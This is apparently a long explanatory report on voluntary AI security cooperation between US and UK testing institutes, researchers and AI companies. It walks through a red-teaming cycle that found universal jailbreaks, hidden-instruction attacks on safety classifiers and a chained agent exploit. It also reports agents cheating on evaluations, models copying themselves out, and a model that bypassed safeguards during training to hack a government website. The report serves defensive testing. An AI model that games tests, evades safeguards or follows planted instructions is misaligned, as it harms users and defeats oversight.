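# Voluntary cooperation between governments, researchers and companies on AI model security

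## Who cooperates on AI model security, and what does each side bring?

AI model security means protecting AI models from theft, misuse and tampering, and keeping them within the limits their operators set. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Public agencies and outside researchers test models before release, look for ways around the defences, and tell the developers what they find. Most of the documented arrangements are in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the bulk of this work depends on voluntary agreement because no general law requires it.

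### Threats to a model and threats from it

A thief would want a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove the developer's protections. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the leading American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and that even developing the option to secure some weights against a state could take years. Part of the difficulty is commercial, because a company cannot lock a model away while many people it has no reason to trust use it every day.

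People can misuse a model without stealing it, for example by using an ordinary customer account to ask for help with malicious code or a dangerous pathogen. Developers respond with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Some users then look for wordings that get past both.

Tampering means altering a model, its training data or its software so that it later misbehaves. A backdoor, for instance, is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the US government's testing centre, includes backdoors in foreign systems among the things that the centre examines. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

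The remaining danger comes from the model itself. It emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. A developer in that position has to contain its own model much as it would an intruder.

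Engineers usually use "security" to mean protection against an adversary. "Safety" is broader and includes harm that a model causes through error or bias, without an attacker. The documents draw the line between them in different places. The companies' 2023 pledges to the White House put testing for biological and cyber risks under safe products, and the protection of model weights under security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the measures differently. It groups controls against theft with controls against a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, calls both containment, and puts safeguards against misuse in a separate class. This grouping is practical because many of the same controls would prevent both theft and self-copying. Safety and security overlap most clearly in red-teaming, which means attacking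 a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. For example, security researchers look for ways around a filter that blocks advice on weapons, although the filter itself is a safety measure.

### What each party holds and lacks

Governments know things about attackers that companies do not. CSET points to US agencies' intelligence and their long experience of running secure facilities. Agencies can also test for dangers whose details are secret. A company has no good way to check its model's answers about nuclear weapons if the correct answers are classified, so the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk. The testing centre and the national laboratories have worked on chemical and biological risk evaluations that use classified datasets.

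Agencies lack the technology. CSET notes that the US government had insight into earlier technologies because it funded and helped to develop them, whereas private companies hold the critical information about frontier AI. Two specialist bodies exist largely to close that gap. The American one, CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has officially been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with drawing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers, but stress that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

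Researchers work at university laboratories, non-profits, and third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or check developers' claims from outside both government and the developer. First, researchers contribute methods for testing models. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) includes an example that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press, in which an AI agent books a flight. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps without human prompting. Older tests check only whether the booking is right, but an agent that passes can still have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will catch only by reading every step.

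Their second contribution is independence, which is fragile because, according to the same report, the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The Society for Computers & Law reports in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that the committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. CSET adds that researchers need protection from account suspensions and legal reprisal when they probe a model in good faith.

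Companies bring the models, usage logs, engineers who can fix faults, and most of the compute (the processors and running time needed to train, run or study a model). The UK AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that non-public tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI helped it search for weaknesses in their safeguards. However, a company cannot judge its own product impartially. The Commons committee found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

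| Party | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public agencies | Intelligence on attackers; classified data; specialist laboratories; experience of securing sensitive sites | Frontier models of their own; a clear view into development; private-sector pay; in the UK, any legal power to demand a model |
| Academic and independent researchers | Test methods; specialist knowledge; a judgement independent of government and developer | Guaranteed access; assured legal protection; compute on the companies' scale |
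| AI companies | Models and weights; usage logs; engineers; most of the compute; details of their own safeguards | Classified threat knowledge; independence when judging their own models |

The rows overlap in practice. Scale AI, a company, contributed a test by publishing DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies determine the risk a model poses in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Companies can also contribute access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give British biosecurity work up to £200 million in model credits, or prepaid use of their models, as Eastern Eye reports in *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

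### What "voluntary" means

An arrangement is voluntary here if no law requires a party to join it. A company or laboratory that signs an agreement may still take on binding obligations, such as keeping information secret or handling a model in a particular way, as it would under any other contract. Cooperation takes three main forms, which differ considerably in how much they specify.

Public pledges are the loosest form of cooperation. A company announces that it will do something, usually alongside other companies and with a government as host, and typically no one can enforce the promise. The White House commitments of July 2023 are the standard example.

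Bilateral agreements are between one agency and one company or research body. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, 2026). They provide for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. CAISI has also signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that is not a model developer.

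In a consortium, several organisations share a standing forum. CSET describes the Frontier Model Forum as an association of six leading AI companies, and suggests that it could pass information among its members and give national security agencies a single point of contact. This would reduce overhead, since an agency could send a warning once instead of contacting each company separately.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

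On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the text. In the four that bear directly on model security, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts; to share information on risks, including attempts to bypass safeguards, with one another and with governments, civil society and academia; to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders; and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The other four covered labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI for social good.

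Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House called the pledges a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pledges remained in place after that, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

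In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to monitor the companies from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public statements up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero.

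In that last figure, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reason not to publicize how it guards its weights, and it had not promised to do so, since only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. Some signatories also largely do not develop models. The scores do show that, nearly eighteen months on, an outsider could not tell whether most signatories had kept the promise most central to security.

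Companies made further promises at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Out-Law News lists those that agreed to government testing of new models before and after deployment: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Ten countries and the European Union joined them in the agreement. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

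At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East made more extensive written commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considers intolerable, how it will measure them, and what it will do as a model approaches the limit. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to be open about how they implemented these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They would share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For most of the leading developers,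 that is the US government. Although the UK co-hosted the summit, the definition gave its institute no special claim to American companies' secrets.

The signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By November 2025 there were twenty signatories, and eight had still published nothing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They acknowledge that the criteria are strict for such a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do. A developer that copied the strongest commitment any rival had made on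 each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The vague wording they found in the frameworks, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", could also make violations harder to prove.

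### Two institutes and their names

The UK and the US both founded AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The UK government started its institute with £100 million, according to TelecomTV's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The US institute grew out of Biden's executive order. Its original task was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested parties together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

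Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

The United States made a more pointed change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, assess both American and foreign systems, and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Its duties still included voluntary agreements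 with developers.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The order left the legal definition unchanged for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its published duties repeat the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

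A change in who directs the centre may matter more than its new name. In October 2026 CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The following month the Associated Press, citing two former officials, wrote that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

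## How do government institutes test companies' models?

Government institutes test commercial AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI and UK AISI do most of the documented testing, and their tests are mainly of two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, when no safeguards restrict it. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the company's refusals, filters and monitoring. Both depend heavily on what the company shares, because an institute with an ordinary customer account sees little more than a customer does.

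### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

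CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported in May 2026. The centre did not list the changes. In 2024 it wrote publicly about safety research and safety risks, but by 2026 NIST was writing about national security testing, "voluntary product improvements", and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the tests changed as much as the wording.

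The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, cover assessment before and after release, as well as other research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to write attack code if it refuses to try. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and attackers. This testing is separate from the classified benchmarks for covered frontier models, which come from the executive order of June 2026. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That is a large number for a small office, but it does not show how thorough each evaluation was.

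NIST (2026) gave more detail on what a memorandum contains in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after deployment. It shares its results confidentially with the company, so that the company can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their test methods. The company also waives its terms of service for CAISI's staff, because those terms would otherwise forbid much of the work, such as trying to defeat a model's safeguards. An ordinary customer who tried that could lose their account.

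The slides list a different type of agreement for organisations without a frontier model. METR, Scale AI, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities work with CAISI under research and data agreements, which give it access to private benchmarks and other proprietary data. More than 290 organisations take part through a consortium. With the private benchmarks, CAISI can test a company's unreleased model on questions the company has never seen. This matters because a developer could train a model on any public test, deliberately or by accident.

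NIST has published only summaries of its agreements with developers. The summaries do not cover how long before a release a company must hand over its model, how long CAISI may keep it, or which models are important enough to test. They also do not cover who decides whether a finding becomes public, or what happens if CAISI discovers a serious danger a few days before a launch. Since the agreements are voluntary, the company could presumably launch the model anyway.

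The standard that a model has to meet is also unclear. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House's cyber office, wrote that CAISI must "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with", as quoted by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI has a reason to keep individual test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them. It has much less reason to keep secret which threats it is most concerned about, such as lone criminals or foreign intelligence services. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell what a good result would mean.

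### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI can draw on specialists from across the federal government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024 and which CAISI now chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department brought in the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security its cybersecurity agency. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

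The taskforce's member agencies lend staff and technical facilities, develop new tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agreements with developers allow evaluators from any of these agencies to join a test, and the evaluators regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

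This arrangement saves a company from negotiating with each agency separately. It also means more people learn what an unreleased model can do. According to NIST's slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. A company that agrees to have its safeguards tested is therefore also informing the NSA and the Pentagon about its model's abilities. The published summaries include no limits on how those agencies may use the information.

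### The British agreements

UK AISI was testing companies' models well before the government signed public memoranda with them. Isaac and Larter (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since November 2023.

The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed the memoranda in 2025. The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dated February. In its one paragraph on security, the department and Anthropic agree to continue the company's research with UK AISI on what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is more tentative. The cooperation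 "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, along with joint safety research and work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind promised more in December, when it agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The two sides also exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. Isaac and Larter describe a research programme that goes beyond testing, including methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning and studies of how AI systems affect people emotionally.

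All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The practical terms of a test must be set out elsewhere, since the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda do not mention testing before release, and UK AISI had already been examining OpenAI's safeguards for two months when the OpenAI memorandum appeared. The memoranda are better understood as political endorsements of work already under way.

They also put the institute in a slightly awkward position. Most of each text is about economic growth, with plans for AI in public services, research and infrastructure, so the department that wants investment from these companies also tests their models. The Google DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. This protects rival bidders but does not shield the testers from commercial interests, although there is no public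 sign that those interests have softened a test result.

Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work to test the company's frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, a wider technology pact with the British government, also commits the two institutes to work towards common measurement methods and to exchange staff.

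Australia is building a similar arrangement. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on new capabilities and risks. Both sides describe it as having no legal effect. The following month Australia agreed to share information with UK AISI on frontier AI, evaluation methods and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so the agreements describe plans more than completed testing.

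### A test from start to finish

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe in unusual detail how a test runs, and together cover three separate pieces of work.

| Testers and company | What they tested | Period | Weaknesses reported |
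|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI | Security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf | July 2025, after earlier access | Two |
| UK AISI with OpenAI | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and the GPT-5 model | From May 2025 through the GPT-5 release in August | More than a dozen reports |
| CAISI and UK AISI with Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude models | About a year, before and after release | Several kinds; no total given |

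#### Scoping

The institute and the company first settle what to test and what counts as a failure. UK AISI's task at OpenAI was to find universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse. Anthropic likewise gave the testers its list of prohibited requests and the criteria for judging an answer.

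Using the company's rules makes sense for testing whether the safeguards work as intended, but it cannot show whether the rules themselves are right. The institutes went somewhat further at Anthropic, where they questioned the company's assumptions about threats and pointed out where it needed more evidence.

#### Access

OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed. It shared its internal guidance on biological misuse and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for signs of danger. It also switched off some protections so that UK AISI could examine others in isolation, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

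Anthropic similarly gave testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could begin with an easy target and work upwards. It also gave them descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the scores that the classifiers assigned to each attempt. Testers can use the scores to see how close an attempt came to succeeding, whereas a normal user sees only that it failed.

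CAISI appears to have had less to work with at OpenAI, though OpenAI may not have described everything it provided. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product.

Real attackers don't have this inside help, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to reach without it. The number of weaknesses found is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was. Deep access is meant to help testers find as many faults as possible in the weeks available, including faults that an outsider might take a year to find.

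#### Testing

UK AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. They tested by hand and with automated tools, and looked at everything from single answers to the finished product. Testing the finished product was especially useful because some faults lay in how OpenAI had configured it rather than in the model or its filters.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why the mix of skills matters. Its team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker, because other protections in the product would block them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and impersonated the user on websites where the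 user had logged in. A team that knew only conventional software security, or only machine learning, might well have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

The two institutes found several kinds of weakness in Anthropic's classifiers. Some attacks misled the classifiers with hidden instructions, and others disguised harmful content so that the classifiers failed to recognise it. The attacks included universal jailbreaks. The testers also built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective one.

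#### Private report

The institutes reported their findings to the companies first. CAISI immediately told OpenAI about the two flaws it had found. UK AISI sent OpenAI detailed written reports, which OpenAI sorted by urgency, and the two teams met about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

This is closer to joint engineering than to an inspection. It is clearly faster, but people who spend months fixing a system together may find it harder to judge it severely. Neither company's account mentions a disagreement with the testers over a finding. There may have been none, or companies may be unlikely to report one in a blog post.

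#### Fixes

OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. In response to UK AISI's reports, it changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also closed the configuration gaps that had let content pass without moderation.

Anthropic patched the weaknesses that involved hidden instructions. For one of the universal jailbreaks, it restructured its safeguards to remove the whole class of vulnerability, because a narrow patch would have stopped only that one attack. An engineer can often correct a conventional software flaw in a day, but when a classifier mislabels disguised content, nobody knows how far the weakness extends or can be sure that a repair covers all of it.

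#### Retesting

UK AISI then tested the strengthened system, OpenAI strengthened it again, and the cycle repeated. OpenAI used earlier results to build special configurations for later rounds. As Anthropic improved its classifiers, it kept giving the institutes the latest versions. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI retested the one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent.

By the end of the testing, according to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the full system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI reasons that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker doing the same, and that the company would eventually ban the account.

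That is a reasonable argument for a model that people can reach only through OpenAI's own service. It is weaker against someone who can keep opening new accounts, and it fails completely if a thief obtains the weights, because the monitoring runs only on OpenAI's computers. The result suggests that attacks now take more effort and resources.

#### Publication

The companies wrote the public accounts of this testing. UK AISI welcomed the companies' two posts on the day they appeared and referred readers to them. CAISI did the same two weeks later, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Neither statement included technical findings.

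There are good reasons not to publish a working method for defeating a safeguard. But an institute could, without helping attackers much, disclose how many serious weaknesses it found, how long each took to find and how many remained at the end. OpenAI gave some of these figures and Anthropic gave almost none, so readers cannot compare the two companies.

The institutes did only part of the testing. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and the company also worked with other outside partners. Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a valid weakness. It has found that these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle faults that require deep knowledge of a system.

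### Measuring what a model can do

Capability tests assess how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed or someone removed them. CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and works with other agencies to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It runs some of the same tests on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

In 2026, for example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, on a cyber range, an artificial computer network where testers can run an attack without harming anyone. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten when the institute tested it again later.

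Each round has ten attempts because a model does not behave identically every time, and a single run could have made the same model look either harmless or alarming. Ten is still few enough that a rise from three successes to six could easily be chance, so the two results are better evidence that the model can do the task than that it had improved. Even the lower figure is serious if an attacker can retry. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. In a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

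CAISI also tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read while working, such as an email. For these tests, it built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated system that keeps refining its attacks and records how much effort it takes to succeed. Many security benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, which CAISI has found often makes models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts.

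A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats by exploiting a loophole in it. CAISI has published research on agents that try to raise their scores on standard evaluations by illegitimate means. Reading every step a model took to check for cheating takes skilled staff time, which is scarce at a small institute.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. DSIT's research spending plans allocate UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. £60 million is roughly $80 million, which fits the Associated Press's estimate of a roughly eight-to-one gap. UK AISI's funding still falls after the first year and then stays flat in cash terms, although the institute will presumably have more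 models to test.

Money matters for this testing mainly because of salaries. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty" and agreed that CAISI needed more resources.

The month before, the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. That would double CAISI's budget, to about a quarter of the British institute's. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment with that figure but withdrew it, saying it was impossible to know yet exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have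 supported him.

A permanent place in law might also help with CAISI's leadership turnover. The centre has had three heads since April 2026. The White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November 2026 the centre still had no permanent head.

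### Publication and the White House

CAISI used to publish some of its results. After OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the American and British institutes published the findings of their joint pre-release test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the findings in each area, and a longer technical report accompanied it. The centre also published its assessments of DeepSeek's models.

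CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to halt publication while the government implemented the new executive order. They also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but Cybersecurity Dive separately noted that NIST's press release had disappeared.

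The halt was supposed to last while the order took effect. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre was still not publishing its research. Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark that autumn through a partnership with CAISI, but the benchmark is a test for others to use and doesn't include the centre's assessment of any company's model.

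Companies lose little from CAISI's public silence, because the centre kept evaluating models internally and nothing in the reporting suggests that it stopped sending developers its findings. Independent researchers, however, cannot check the centre's methods, other governments without their own agreements learn less, and customers have only the developer's account of a test.

The informal reporting to a White House office is the latest stage of a change in reporting lines that began around April 2026, when, according to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him. The three senior officials whom the administration plans to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

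Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. But if the government centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not detect one, which makes the two changes more troubling together than either would be alone.

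Kratsios's testimony gives some support to the opposing view that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. He already had a hand in running the centre when he told Congress that it would benefit from more resources. But the White House's own conduct is evidence against this view. Its national security memorandum of June 2026 left CAISI out of the section on AI threats, and some officials complained that the executive order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. White House AI advisers have also warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

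The institutes' independence from the companies is a separate problem. OpenAI has campaigned for CAISI, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger centre to do it. A company may lobby for its own examiner because the examiner is useful or because it is undemanding. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent support the first explanation, because a company has good reason to want such flaws found before a criminal finds them. They are weaker evidence about a case in which CAISI advised delaying a profitable release.

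Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questioned in comments to the Associated Press what role remains for government testing now that the largest companies are being encouraged to build their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. The most convincing answer is classified knowledge, because no private evaluator can offer the taskforce's range of secret expertise, though this is also the part of CAISI's work that the public is least likely to see.

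## What do the 2026 White House order and accord ask of companies?

In 2026 the White House asked AI companies for two kinds of voluntary cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners receive them. Trusted partners are organisations that get a powerful model before the public does, usually to strengthen their own defences. The order gives the National Security Agency, rather than CAISI, the central role in the testing, and the government has not published the detailed rules. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on how those companies should monitor their own models and who should check the monitoring.

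### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to set up a system of early review: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies they must consult, and Section 3 does not name CAISI.

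The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of standard tests of a model's cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI and its partner agencies do test for that danger under their own agreements.

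Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The word "other" means that the government is the first trusted partner, and the 30 days run up to the other partners' access, not the public launch.

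The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These matter to developers because a foreign intelligence service would want to steal an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. But under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency let a model leak, the developer would have to rely on a separate contract or some other law.

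Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. A company can therefore decline to take part, or release a covered model without waiting, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. The clause limits only what officials can claim section 3 authorises, so it would not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think that taking part may prove close to mandatory in practice.

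### The May draft

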